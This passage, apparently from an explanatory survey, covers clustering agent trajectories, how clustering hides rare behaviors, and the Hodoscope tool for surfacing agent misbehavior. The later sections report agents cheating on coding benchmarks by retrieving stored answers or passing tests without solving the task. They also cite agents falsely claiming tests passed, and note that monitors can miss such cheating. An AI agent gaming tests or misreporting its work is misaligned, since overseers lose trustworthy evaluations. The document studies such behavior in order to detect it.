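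A study with ten people gave the method some support in the grid world. Participants chose an attributed trajectory as the best explanation of a decision 70% of the time, though they considered another attributed trajectory no more relevant than a random one. The study tested whether the explanations seem plausible, but participants didn't have to sort unseen trajectories, so it didn't test whether the members of a cluster behave alike.

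Rishav and colleagues object that long trajectories make such explanations imprecise. The objection applies most clearly to the grid world, where the trajectories were whole episodes. *TREX* (2026) instead clusters segments of trajectories from a trained expert policy, and extends the approach to agents that balance several objectives. It then trains new policies on data that leaves out particular clusters and measures how far their rewards and actions move from the expert's.

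### Attempts to reproduce the clusters

The reproducibility study whose Seaquest results appeared in the first section, *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* by Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues, tested, among other claims, the original claim that trajectories in the same cluster share a high-level pattern. The researchers confirmed this in the grid world but could not validate it in Seaquest and HalfCheetah, where their clusters differed from the original ones.

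This is a stricter version of the resampling test, because other people repeated the whole process instead of drawing new samples from the same embeddings. The failure is also harder to interpret, because the original researchers had published code only for the grid world, and a different encoder, data preparation or random start could have changed the clusters. The original clusters may still be meaningful, but until somebody finds them again, names like "taking long forward strides" describe clusters from only one run of the method.

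Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried DBSCAN in place of X-means to see how much the patterns depended on the algorithm. The two algorithms work very differently, so a group that both find is less likely to be a side effect of either one. To compare their results fairly with the adjusted Rand index, the analyst has to decide how to handle DBSCAN's noise points. Leaving them out makes agreement look better if they are the doubtful cases, and treating them as one cluster implies that they have something in common.

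The number of trajectories also mattered. With 60, the researchers found that trajectories in the same cluster had the same length, but they no longer found this with 250. Sixty trajectories in ten clusters, as in the original study, average six per cluster, so a shared length could easily be a coincidence. Length is also a poor sign of a strategy in a grid world because it depends heavily on how far from a goal the agent starts. The researchers nevertheless regard the original claim as confirmed for the grid world, which is reasonable if the trajectories in each cluster still shared other patterns.

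A second team, Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), rebuilt the Seaquest and HalfCheetah experiments and tried another clustering method in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*. They were more positive than the first team, concluding that the attribution method was effective. But their participants had more trouble interpreting the explanations in the more complex environments, the same ones where the first team could not validate the clusters. The two teams' conclusions are compatible, because removing a cluster can change an agent's decisions even if no simple description fits the cluster's members.

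### Counting patterns in test failures

The effect of the cut is clearest in *Learning from the Test*, which looks for starting states where a trained agent performs worse than it could. Nobody knows the best possible return in most tasks, so the researchers trained a second agent, the challenger, for comparison:

1. For two hours, a testing program varied the starting states in search of crashes and similar failures, and recorded every trajectory.
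2. The challenger learned from those recordings by offline reinforcement learning.
3. For another two hours, the program picked earlier starts, altered them slightly and ran both agents from each new one.
4. The program kept every start from which the challenger earned a higher return.

The program kept a start whenever the agent fell short, even if it didn't crash. A fraction of a point was enough in Walker2D, where the agent averaged about 3,900. The search favored starts that led to unfamiliar states, large shortfalls or different routes by the two agents. The resulting trajectories are therefore a deliberately varied set of the agent's weaker performances and don't represent its usual play.

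Many different starts can expose the same weakness, so the researchers clustered the agent's trajectories to see how many behaviors were involved. They used dynamic time warping and hierarchical clustering, and cut the tree at 10, 20 and 30% of the largest merging distance. The averages over five runs were:

| | CartPole | MountainCar | Acrobot | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts found | 106 | 3,752 | 5,450 | 1,739 | 1,543 |
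| Patterns at 10% | 100 | 4 | 279 | 1,030 | 1,506 |
| Patterns at 20% | 25 | 3 | 131 | 94 | 1,111 |
| Patterns at 30% | 4 | 3 | 55 | 57 | 445 |

CartPole requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, Acrobot swinging up a two-part pendulum, and Hopper hopping on one leg.

Clustering can be useful in MountainCar, where it reduces thousands of test results to three or four patterns and the choice of cut hardly matters. In CartPole, it finds either 100 patterns or 4, depending on a setting that nobody can choose from the data alone. In Hopper, the number of patterns falls by a factor of eleven between the first two cuts.

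The number of patterns in Walker2D never settles. At the tightest cut, almost every trajectory is its own pattern, and at the loosest there are still 445 patterns, averaging 3.5 trajectories each. The researchers attribute the small number of patterns in MountainCar to its simple states and few actions. By the same reasoning, the large number in Walker2D may reflect the robot's body more than its strategies. Two trajectories of a walker with six powered joints can differ slightly in posture at every step, and dynamic time warping adds up those differences over episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

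Setting the cut at a percentage of the largest merging distance also makes it sensitive to outliers. If the last merge happens at a distance of 100, the 10% cut is at 10. A single outlying trajectory that joins the tree at 300 moves the cut to 30, which may merge patterns unrelated to it. Counts for different agents are therefore hard to compare, even with the same percentage.

### What a count of strategies means

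Saying that an agent "has four strategies" is incomplete without the description, distance, cut and starting states used to get that count. MountainCar has three or four patterns here, while the earlier study of the same task found 17 or 42 clusters. None of these is the number of strategies for the task in general. The counts don't conflict, because the two studies used different agents and starting states, and one clustered whole trajectories while the other clustered segments of network activations.

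The ambiguity may be less serious in practice than in theory. Hu and colleagues argue that realistic data can yield stable and meaningful groupings. If the same four groups appear in most resamples and over a wide range of cuts, then having four groups is at least a property of the data under that description.

These tests usually support a claim about the minimum number of strategies better than a claim about the exact number. Suppose an analyst finds six clusters, four of them stable. Another agent's episodes from the same starts fall into one of those four just as often as the first agent's, so the analyst attributes that cluster to the situation. Viewers recognize the other three, and blocking a side room changes two of them as predicted. The analyst can then report that the agent has at least two strategies in the recorded situations and describe the third as likely. The tests don't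 establish a maximum, because each cluster may contain several strategies and the episodes may not include every strategy the agent has.

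## How clustering loses rare behaviors

Suppose an analyst has recorded 1,000 episodes of the guarded-goal game, and in 10 of them the agent lures the guard into the side room. The sample has captured the behavior, but the analyst can still lose it when describing the episodes, grouping them, handling those that fit no cluster, or reading the clusters.

### Short events in long averages

In a longer version of the game, with 1,000 steps per episode, the luring might take only five steps, which make up 0.5% of any average over the episode. Suppose one feature records whether the guard is away from the goal. In ordinary episodes, this is true for 5% of steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between episodes. Luring adds half a percentage point, or a quarter of a standard deviation, so an episode with luring looks ordinary.

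Recording whether the guard ever enters the side room would make the difference obvious, but the analyst would have to think of that feature beforehand. A more general precaution is to record each feature's maximum, or the longest stretch for which it holds, as well as its average.

Averaging over many episodes removes even more. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 64,380 attempts by language-model agents to fix problems in real software projects. The agents came in 126 configurations, each combining a language model with a framework that supplies its tools and workflow. The paper groups these configurations by 16 features, such as the share of actions that are tests and how often the agent repeats a command. Each configuration has hundreds of runs, so the paper uses each feature's median across them, which is more stable than the value from any single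 run.

This stability also hides rare behaviors. If a configuration has 500 runs and gets stuck repeating a command in 20 of them, its median repetition rate is 0, the same as if it never got stuck. The median would still be 0 if it got stuck in 249 runs.

The medians suit the researchers' goal of comparing configurations, and their main analysis used individual runs, but the clusters describe only a configuration's typical run. Before clustering, the researchers also reduced the 16 features to three principal components, which can remove most of the information in a feature that varies independently of the others.

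### Why k-means splits the large group

K-means searches for the grouping with the smallest sum of squared distances to the cluster means, and that grouping may not isolate a small group. Suppose one number describes each of 1,000 episodes. The numbers for 990 ordinary episodes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 10 all lie at a distance $d$ from the curve's mean. With two clusters, k-means can either isolate the 10 or split the large group and put the 10 in the nearer half.

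If it isolates the ten, the large group contributes its full variance and the ten contribute nothing:

$$W_{\text{isolate}}=990\times 1=990$$

If it splits the large group at the mean, each half has a variance of $1-2/\pi$, or about 0.363, and a center 0.80 from the mean. Adding ten episodes to a half with 495 increases the sum by $495\times 10/505$ times the squared distance between their centers:

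$$W_{\text{split}}=990\times 0.363+\frac{495\times 10}{505}(d-0.80)^2\approx 360+9.8\,(d-0.80)^2$$

| Distance of the ten, in standard deviations | Isolate the ten | Split the large group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 990 | 407 |
| 6 | 990 | 625 |
| 8 | 990 | 868 |
| 9 | 990 | 1,019 |
| 10 | 990 | 1,190 |

The two sums are equal at a distance of 8.8 standard deviations. K-means can improve the split slightly by moving the cut toward the ten, which raises the break-even distance to 8.9. Ten episodes at a distance of six would be an obvious separate group in a plot, because ordinary episodes rarely lie more than three or four standard deviations from the mean. But k-means would still get a lower sum by splitting the ordinary episodes. A single unusual episode among 1,000 would have to be about 26 standard deviations away for k-means to separate it.

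*Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) reports that k-means and many of its variants tend to produce clusters of similar size even when the real groups differ greatly in size, a tendency researchers call the "uniform effect". *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, explains that the center of a small cluster gradually moves into the large one.

In the example, suppose the ten rare episodes are at a distance of six from the mean of the large group, and k-means starts with one center on them and the other at that mean. The boundary is halfway between, at three, and on average about one ordinary episode lies beyond it. That episode pulls the small cluster's center in to about 5.7, which moves the boundary in and adds a few more ordinary episodes. The cluster has about 60 members after ten rounds and eventually more than 400.

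If the ten rare episodes lie at a distance of eight and k-means starts with them in their own cluster, they would probably stay there, because hardly any ordinary episodes lie beyond four, the midpoint between the two cluster centers. But an analyst who runs k-means many times and keeps the result with the lowest sum of squared distances would discard this one, at 990, in favor of one that splits the large group, at 868 or slightly less.

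Ordinary variation in one feature can also hide a difference in another. If the 990 episodes vary mainly in length and the ten differ only in where the guard ends up, that difference has to be about eight times the standard deviation of length, in the analyst's chosen scale, for clustering to isolate the ten. Dividing every feature by its standard deviation helps. A yes-or-no feature that is true in 10 of 1,000 episodes has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so dividing by it puts the two groups about 10 apart, just enough to separate them. But if two ordinary features rise and fall together, splitting the large group along both can again reduce the sum more than isolating the ten.

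### More clusters

Using more clusters often helps. In the one-dimensional example, a third cluster lowers the break-even distance from about nine standard deviations to between five and six, because a second cut through the large group saves less than the first. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) shows a similar case with one large group and two small ones. K-means missed both small groups with three clusters, but with six it found them and split the large group into four.

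This may fail for an agent's episodes for several reasons. The analyst doesn't know how many clusters are enough, and when episodes vary in many independent ways, k-means has many more ways to divide the ordinary ones. The result also depends on the starting centers. If k-means starts from ten randomly chosen episodes, the chance that they include any of the ten with luring is only about 10%. A common variant, k-means++, chooses starting centers that are far apart, which makes it more likely to pick an episode from a remote group, but also more likely to pick a single outlier.

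K-means may split the ten episodes across several clusters, whatever number the analyst chooses, if the agent lures the guard in a different way each time or the episodes differ greatly afterwards. Even if k-means isolates them, they will be one small cluster among many, most of which are arbitrary subdivisions of ordinary play.

### Minimum sizes and linkage rules

Density-based methods don't balance cluster sizes, but they usually have a minimum size. HDBSCAN, an extension of DBSCAN, tries a range of radii and keeps the clusters that persist over many of them. As *Intermediate Interaction Strategies for Collective Behavior* (2025) explains, HDBSCAN labels a connected group as noise if it has fewer members than the minimum. With a minimum of 20, it labels the ten luring episodes as noise even if they are identical and far from everything else.

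Such minimums are common. *Scene Graph-Guided Generative AI Framework for Synthesizing and Evaluating Industrial Hazard Scenarios* (2025) uses 30, partly to suppress spurious tiny clusters. *UniMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for language models, defaults to 50. With a minimum of 50, a behavior that occurs in less than 5% of 1,000 episodes cannot form its own cluster.

The HDBSCAN algorithm labels an item "noise" when the item doesn't belong to a large enough group. *Clustering without clusters* (2026), which applies HDBSCAN to recordings of brain activity, points out that the label doesn't mean the recording itself was noisy.

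Clustering can miss real strategies. *From data to concepts via wiring diagrams* (2025) used DBSCAN on 125 episodes in which an agent won a game. The clusters gave sequences of events that were enough to win, but they didn't cover all the winning strategies.

Hierarchical clustering is often better at isolating a small group. *Clustering* (2018), a critique of how people choose clustering methods, notes that linkage rules ignore how unequal the clusters are, whereas k-means may split a dense group and put distant items in with one of the parts. Under single linkage, the ten episodes at a distance of six would join the others last, because the gap between them and the nearest ordinary episode is far wider than the gaps among ordinary episodes. An analyst who asks for two clusters would get the 990 ordinary episodes in one and these ten in the other.

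Complete linkage is less reliable because it measures the distance between two clusters by their two most distant members. The 990 ordinary episodes span about 6.5 standard deviations, while the ten rare episodes and the upper half of the ordinary ones span only 6. The algorithm may therefore merge the ten with the upper half before it joins the two halves. Single linkage, however, isolates any other stray episode just as readily as the rare ones. In a messy dataset, it might produce a dozen single-episode clusters and one cluster with everything else.

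### Handling the leftovers

Points left out of every cluster can make up much of the data. *Cities cluster into growth regimes that propagate shocks* (2026) used HDBSCAN on the growth of 8,808 urban areas, and the algorithm labeled 3,754 of them (43%) as noise. To compare the result with k-means, the researchers assigned each noise area to the nearest k-means center. They also checked the result when all the noise counted as disagreement.

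This kind of reassignment is reasonable for a comparison, but some methods make it part of the final clustering. *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) trains a classifier on the items that HDBSCAN clustered and uses it to assign every noise point to a cluster. The Mountain Car study did something similar with its noise segments. If an analyst did this with the guarded-goal episodes, the ten luring episodes might end up in the cluster for direct attacks, and the final result would not show that they had fitted poorly.

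Another option is to group all the unassigned points together. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) studied whether the steps a language-model agent takes reveal if it will succeed. The agents attempted each task up to 50 times. For every step, the researchers turned the action and the environment's response into lists of numbers. They then clustered the steps from all attempts at the same task using HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of five, and put all unassigned steps into a single extra "outlier state".

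When a cluster must contain at least five steps, an action that occurs once in each of four attempts out of 50 (8%) can't form its own cluster. It gets the same outlier label as every other unusual step for that task, so deleting a customer's record in one attempt and asking an irrelevant question in another may appear as the same state. But an action that an agent repeats five times in a single attempt can form a cluster, because the minimum applies to steps rather than attempts.

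Pooling the outliers may do little harm when the goal is to predict success. Simple classifiers that used only the sequence of states worked well on two of the three benchmarks. On a function-calling test, the best classifier scored a random successful attempt above a random failed one about 95% of the time for one model. The outliers also stay visible in the pooled state, which the paper's diagram marks separately. Someone looking for rare behavior would still have to read the individual steps in that state.

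*SARL* (2026), which clusters the reasoning steps of language models, also puts noise points into a separate cluster. *UniMem* leaves noise items out of the current round's model update but stores them for later rounds of clustering. This suits rare behavior better, because a behavior with too few examples now may have enough after the next batch of episodes.

### Small clusters that analysts set aside

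An analyst may ignore a rare behavior that the algorithm has isolated. Sequeira and colleagues set aside their two-episode StarCraft II cluster as too small to characterize. In the study of 126 agent configurations, Ma and colleagues preferred five clusters to four or six, although four had a better silhouette score, which measures how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the next nearest one. Using four would have merged two groups whose difference matters in practice: agents that find the relevant code before editing, and agents that alternate between editing and testing.

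The researchers rejected a split into six clusters partly because the sixth contained only three outlying configurations. Those three are 2.4% of the configurations, and at the average number of runs per configuration they would account for about 1,500 attempts. Rejecting the split makes sense for a short list of common types, and it didn't affect the main results. But the six-cluster split would be more interesting to someone looking for unusual agents.

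*Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with single answers. The researchers built a small agent that decides whether users may access a protected resource. Its instructions were to reject users who are "unauthorized and untrusted", which leaves it unclear whether one of these is enough for rejection. They asked it about the same user 100 times and got 98 valid answers. K-means put 58 answers in one cluster, 37 in another and 3 in clusters of their own.

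K-means could probably isolate single answers here because the others were so similar within their clusters that an odd one was many standard deviations away. The researchers treated the three singletons as negligible, which was reasonable because they wanted to find the ambiguity behind the two main kinds of answer, and a later step compares 20 samples from each cluster. In a real access-control system, though, an answer that appears once in 98 attempts may be a serious fault, and reading all three takes about a minute.

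Analysts can also exclude rare behavior by design. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built tests of bad behavior from 252,557 recorded sessions of coding and general-purpose agents. One language model extracted possible problems from 20,000 sessions reserved for discovery, and another grouped equivalent problems into families. For their evaluation, the researchers kept 28 families that recurred and that a program could locate from recorded events, including leaking secrets and claiming that tests had passed without running them.

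A destructive action that occurred in only one of the 20,000 sessions would not count as recurring, however serious it was. Users can request a test for a behavior outside the catalog, but only if they have already thought of that behavior. By default, the system also needs at least five examples to build a test. This minimum is much less restrictive than the same one in *Divergent Paths*, because Min and colleagues could search 232,557 sessions for examples, while *Divergent Paths* had only 50 attempts at one task.

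### The case for ignoring small clusters

Analysts have good reasons to ignore small clusters. Many result from starting conditions, such as two episodes that happened to begin in the same corner. Small clusters also produce coincidences, like the shared trajectory lengths in the grid world that disappeared with more data. *Learning from the Test* found hundreds of patterns in its simulated walker, and few people would want to read about all of them.

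A summary also has to omit something. If it gave three episodes of luring as much space as 600 direct attacks, it would misrepresent how the agent usually plays.

These are good arguments for leaving a small cluster out of the main summary, but not for skipping its episodes entirely. If ten small clusters have at most ten episodes each, reviewing them all means watching at most 100 episodes instead of 1,000. A behavior can also still be important if it is linked to the starting conditions. If the agent lures the guard only from one unusual position, but does so every time it starts there, the behavior is rare because the position is rare.

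An analyst can check whether a rare behavior was an accident by running the agent again from the same starting states with new random draws. If the agent lures the guard in most of the new episodes, the cluster reflects a repeatable response to those situations. If it never does so again, an unlikely sequence of events may have caused the original behavior, and the analyst must decide whether the behavior matters enough to collect more examples.

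### Keeping rare behavior visible

The analyst should keep a separate list of the episodes originally labeled as noise, even if another part of the analysis needs every episode to have a cluster. The analyst can then read some or all of them and cluster them again when new episodes arrive. Varying the minimum cluster size also helps. *Clustering without clusters* tries values from 0.25% to 12% of the data and records the number of clusters and the share of noise each time. *CODEX* (2023), which presents a method for explaining trained agents, includes summaries of the same StarCraft II episode with minimums of 20 and 10. If a group of ten episodes appears when the minimum falls from 20 to 10, the analyst should look at it before choosing the larger value.

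An analyst should review every small cluster. For a cluster of two or three episodes, this means watching all of them and comparing each with an ordinary episode that started similarly. The analyst should write down what happened even if no general description fits, because "the guard followed the agent into the side room" is more useful to a later reader than "too few to characterize".

Large clusters need a second round of clustering, since a small group may be hidden inside one. The analyst should choose and scale the features again using only the episodes in that cluster, because differences between clusters no longer matter. Small groups are easier to isolate in this round. In the k-means example, ten unusual episodes had to be about nine standard deviations away from 990 ordinary ones to be isolated, but only about 5.5 away from 290. The standard deviation within one cluster is usually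 smaller too, which shortens the required distance further. The new groups need the same tests as the original ones.

The final report should give the size of every cluster, the minimum cluster size, the number of leftovers, and how many of the small clusters and leftovers somebody reviewed. For the guarded-goal game, it might list 610 direct attacks, 290 attacks with the ally, 78 episodes of waiting, 10 episodes of luring and 12 leftovers, all of which the analyst watched.

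## Finding unexpected behavior by comparing groups of agents

Suppose a new checkpoint of the agent in the guarded-goal game lures the guard away in 600 of 1,000 episodes, while the previous checkpoint never did. An analyst who searches the new episodes for small clusters and leftovers will miss the luring, because it is now the agent's most common strategy. Comparing the two checkpoints would reveal it.

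*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) applies this idea to agents built from language models. Its premise is that misbehavior is seldom equally common across agents and tests. If one agent exploits a flaw in a test, the same behavior is probably less common in other agents, and in that agent on tests without the flaw. The paper's tool, also called Hodoscope, looks for actions that one group takes more often than the others. A person then reads some of these actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

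The researchers give an example of why they don't leave this decision to a language model. An agent that was supposed to fix some software instead retrieved the finished fix from records it shouldn't have been able to access. When they showed this action to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the action a routine step and recognized the problem only after they described the exploit. This is a single case, but an automatic checker could easily miss other kinds of cheating that nobody has described to it.

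### From actions to a map

An action here is one use of a tool, such as running a command or editing a file. Hodoscope processes the actions in six steps:

1. A language model summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its probable reason.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers.
3. A method called t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbors together, gives each action a position on a two-dimensional map.
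4. The program estimates how densely each group's actions fill every part of the map.
5. It subtracts the average density of the other groups from the density of the group under study.
6. It picks actions for a person to read, favoring large differences and actions unlike those already picked.

Without summaries, actions tend to group by project, because agents doing the same thing in different programs, such as searching for a function, use commands whose names have little in common. The summaries therefore have to leave out the names of files, libraries and functions. They also have to indicate when an action failed. Zhong and colleagues refined the summarizer's instructions on 19 hand-picked actions, none of which involved cheating, until similar actions had similar embeddings.

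To keep a large group from dominating the map, the program copies actions from the smaller groups, with slight random changes, until all groups are the same size. It removes the copies before estimating densities. Running the language models on one set of 11,855 actions cost about $35.

### Subtracting densities

To estimate a group's density, the program places a small bell-shaped bump on each of its actions and averages the bumps. The density is high wherever many of the group's actions lie close together. For group $g$ at point $p$ on the map, the density difference is

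$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p)$$

where $\hat f_g$ is the density of group $g$ and $K$ is the number of groups. A positive difference means that the group acts this way more than the others do on average.

Suppose we compare agent A with agents B and C, and look at four of A's actions:

| Action by A | Density of A | Density of B | Density of C | Difference |
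|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a stored answer | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Retrieve another stored answer | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Rewrite a whole file | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Run the tests | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.26 | −0.18 |

A reader can explore the map directly, where red areas mark positive differences and a click opens the original action. Hodoscope can also suggest a reading order. It starts with the action that has the largest difference, then repeatedly picks the action with the highest score:

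$$\mathrm{score}(i)=w\big(\Delta_g(x_i)\big)\cdot\min_{j\in S}\|x_i-x_j\|$$

The set $S$ contains the actions already picked, and $x_i$ is the position of action $i$ on the map. The function $w$ converts positive differences to weights between 0.1 and 1, and negative ones to weights between 0 and 0.1. In the example, the four weights are 1, 0.93, 0.4 and 0.

The reader sees the first retrieval first. Suppose the second retrieval is 0.1 away from it on the map, the rewriting is 2 away and the test run is 4 away. Their scores are 0.093, 0.8 and 0, so the reader sees the rewriting next instead of a near-copy of the first retrieval. The diversity variant of HIGHLIGHTS serves a similar purpose, but unlike Hodoscope, it needs the agent's action values. The distances in the score only roughly measure how much two actions differ, because t-SNE doesn't preserve larger distances well.

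### Three sets of agent logs

Zhong and colleagues tested the tool on more than 63,000 actions from three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks:

| Benchmark | Group studied | Comparison | Clear misbehavior in the group studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5, 940 actions | 14 other models, 17,563 actions | 17.3% of actions |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible tasks, 26,375 actions | GPT-5 on the original tasks, 6,966 actions | 1.1% |
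| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder-V1, 4,006 actions | four other models, 7,853 actions | 3.3% |

Commit0 asks an agent to rewrite code that the benchmark's creators removed from a software library. The map showed a distinctive cluster of actions by MiniMax-M2.5. When the researchers read a few of them, they found that the agent was retrieving the removed code instead of writing it. Nobody had known of this flaw. After the researchers reported it, the maintainers closed the loophole, and five models scored lower in new runs:

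| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

The result for MiniMax-M2.5 is convincing, especially as its runs took almost four times as long once it had to write the code. The results for the other four models are less certain. All ten scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so they probably come from 16 tasks, of which MiniMax-M2.5 lost five and the other models lost two each. Ordinary variation between runs could partly explain a loss of two tasks, and the list includes only models that the researchers consider affected.

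The other two benchmarks tested whether Hodoscope could find known misbehavior. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that no agent can pass honestly. The map showed several clusters of actions that satisfied the tests without solving the task, and the researchers read 12 actions to identify the different kinds. In the SWE-bench logs, an outdated setup had given iQuest-Coder-V1 access to later fixes, and the agent retrieved them.

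Zhong and colleagues describe these rediscoveries as blind, although two of the team had helped create ImpossibleBench and so already knew what cheating on it looked like. Someone new to the benchmark might need more time to recognize the same actions as cheating.

### How soon the first case appears

To measure reading effort, the researchers used the rank of the first confirmed case, which is the number of actions a person reads up to and including the first clear example of misbehavior. A fixed rule for each benchmark decided which actions counted. The ranks below are averages over ten runs, each with a random half of every group's actions and a new map. The figure after ± is the standard deviation, where the paper gives one:

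| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| Density of the studied group only | 1 | 62 ± 72 | 4 ± 3 |
| Distance only | 11 ± 8 | 149 ± 107 | 40 ± 30 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 ± 3 | 8 ± 7 | 31 ± 14 |
| Hodoscope with weaker language models | 2 ± 2 | 2 | 4 ± 1 |
| HDBSCAN across groups | 4 ± 4 | 20 ± 24 | 87 ± 45 |
| Random reading | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 | 29 ± 4 |

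Hodoscope required reading the fewest actions to find a clear case of misbehavior in Commit0 and SWE-bench. In ImpossibleBench, only its version with weaker models required fewer. Its advantage over random reading depends heavily on how common the misbehavior is. In Commit0, where more than one action in six was a clear case, Hodoscope required reading about five fewer actions than random reading did, compared with almost 90 fewer in ImpossibleBench.

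The spreads for random reading look small because each run averages 100 random orders. In a single random order, the position of the first case varies by nearly as much as its average. One person might find a case in ImpossibleBench after reading ten actions, and another only after reading 200.

For the clustering comparison, Zhong and colleagues clustered the comparison groups' actions on the map with HDBSCAN, the density-based algorithm that leaves noise points out of its clusters. They then ranked the studied group's actions by how poorly each fit those clusters. On average, this method beat random reading in Commit0 and ImpossibleBench, although the advantage in Commit0 was smaller than the spread. In the SWE-bench logs, it took three times as many actions as random reading.

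These results are probably better than an analyst would get in practice, because the researchers used the known cases to choose the best minimum cluster size for each benchmark (128 for Commit0, 256 for ImpossibleBench and 2 for SWE-bench). An analyst looking for unknown behavior would have no known cases to use for this.

Clustering does badly here because its ranking can't distinguish a habit of the studied agent from a one-off action when neither fits the other groups' clusters. Hodoscope can tell them apart because the density difference is large only where the studied group has many similar actions. Picking actions purely for their distance from earlier picks has the same weakness as clustering, and on average it was slower than random reading on all three benchmarks.

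An analyst could instead cluster the actions of all groups together and compare how often each group appears in each cluster, as Jaderberg and colleagues did with the fingerprints of their capture-the-flag agents. This would distinguish habits from one-off actions, but Zhong and colleagues did not test it.

The evidence for comparing groups comes mainly from ImpossibleBench. When the program ignored the other groups and favored dense parts of the map, the average rank on ImpossibleBench worsened from 4 to 62. In the SWE-bench logs it worsened only from 3 to 4, and in Commit0 it didn't change.

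### What the comparison can miss

Hodoscope needs a suitable comparison group. If the groups have different tools or tasks, those may cause the largest differences between them, much as the StarCraft II clusters partly reflected scenarios. An older agent with the same tools and tasks is often a better choice.

Subtracting the other agents' average density hides a behavior that all groups share equally. Suppose the studied agent has a density of 0.30 at some exploit. If all 14 other agents have the same density there, the difference is 0. If only 4 of them do and the rest have none, the others average 0.086 and the difference is 0.21. An analyst who suspects that all groups use an exploit could add a group that can't use it, for example by rerunning the agents in an environment with tighter access.

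Subtraction also gives more weight to common behavior than to rare behavior. Suppose the studied agent edits files in 22% of its actions and the other agents in 18%, while it deletes records in 0.5% of its actions and the others never do. If both kinds of action fill equally large areas of the map, the difference for editing is eight times the difference for deletion. The Hellinger distance would instead give deletion about two and a half times as much weight as editing. Rare actions can still stand out on Hodoscope's map if they are close together, as the ImpossibleBench result suggests, but the researchers acknowledge that misbehavior in a single run may not form a visible cluster.

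The summaries can also hide misbehavior, although without them Hodoscope did no better than random reading on the SWE-bench logs. Summaries from weaker models worked about as well, so the quality of the model doesn't seem critical. The instructions may matter more. The model is instructed to leave out file names and the contents of successful output, so an agent that opens a file of stored answers could get the same summary as one that opens any other file. An analyst looking for unauthorized access should keep that information. Each summary also covers a single action, so the map may not show a plan whose steps are all ordinary.

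The ranks depend on some favorable conditions. They count only actions from the group with the known problem, but an analyst usually doesn't know which group to read. In Commit0, the researchers looked at MiniMax-M2.5 because it was the best open-weight model at the time. Checking the first four actions of all 15 models would mean reading 60 actions, which is still manageable.

For Commit0 and SWE-bench, the rule also counted any command that read certain stored records, which agents sometimes do for legitimate reasons. Some of the "confirmed" cases may have been harmless, so the true ranks may be higher, meaning further down the list. But the rules also missed subtler misbehavior, which might have appeared earlier in the list.

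A reader also has to recognize the first case. In ImpossibleBench, an average of only 1.2 of the first 20 suggested actions were clear cases, compared with 0.2 of 20 random actions. If the reader dismisses that one action as routine, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the retrieved repair, the short list helps little. The researchers were the only readers in the case studies, and they needed less than ten minutes for each study.

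Measuring the rank of a first case requires knowing the cases in advance. People had already found two of the three problems, and the Commit0 problem is in the test because Hodoscope found it. The ranks therefore show how quickly the tool leads to the kinds of problems that it or earlier investigators could find, but not how many others it misses. Still, the Commit0 discovery is a success, and the lower scores after the fix are better evidence of that than a reader's opinion of the cluster.

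### Using a discovery in later checks

Once someone has found a new kind of misbehavior, they can use an automatic monitor to look for more of it. Zhong and colleagues had several language models judge whether entire runs involved cheating, and added six examples from the ImpossibleBench map to the models' instructions. With the examples, the chance that a monitor rates a random cheating run as more suspicious than a random honest one rose from 62% to 68% for GPT-4o-mini and from 68% to 71% for GPT-4.1.

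The examples didn't help stronger monitors. GPT-5.4-nano stayed at about 91%, and GPT-5.4-mini fell from 97% to 93%. With false alarms limited to 5%, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of cheating runs without the examples but only 58% with them. The researchers suspect that the examples made it focus on specific tricks at the expense of its broader judgment. This is a reason to test a monitor with and without examples before relying on them.

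### Building a list of categories

Density differences show where to read, but they don't list what agents do. One way to get a list is to start with fixed categories. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derived 10 main actions and 120 detailed categories from published descriptions of agents, then compared 100 runs from each of three agents. In the sample from SWE-Agent, which repairs software, 29.5% of the labeled passages were about carrying out actions, compared with 17.3% for HyperAgent, which does similar work.

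Fixed categories make agents easy to compare, but they can hide unexpected behavior. An agent that looks up the answer to its test might be labeled as retrieving information, the same as one that reads the documentation. The tool can propose new detailed categories, but only for passages that don't seem to fit an existing one.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, build the categories from the transcripts instead. Grounded theory is a method from the social sciences in which researchers label events in their material, group the labels into categories and revise the categories as they collect more. They stop when new material adds no new categories, a point they call saturation. The system built by Lu and colleagues, AutoTraceGT, uses language models for each step:

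1. One model reads a transcript in pieces and gives each stretch of behavior a label of two to five words, along with a quotation as evidence.
2. Another groups the labels from a batch of 30 transcripts into categories and notes how these are related.
3. A third compares the new categories with a running list, called the codebook, and adds, merges, splits or flags them.
4. When the codebook has settled, a fourth writes an account of what makes runs succeed or fail.

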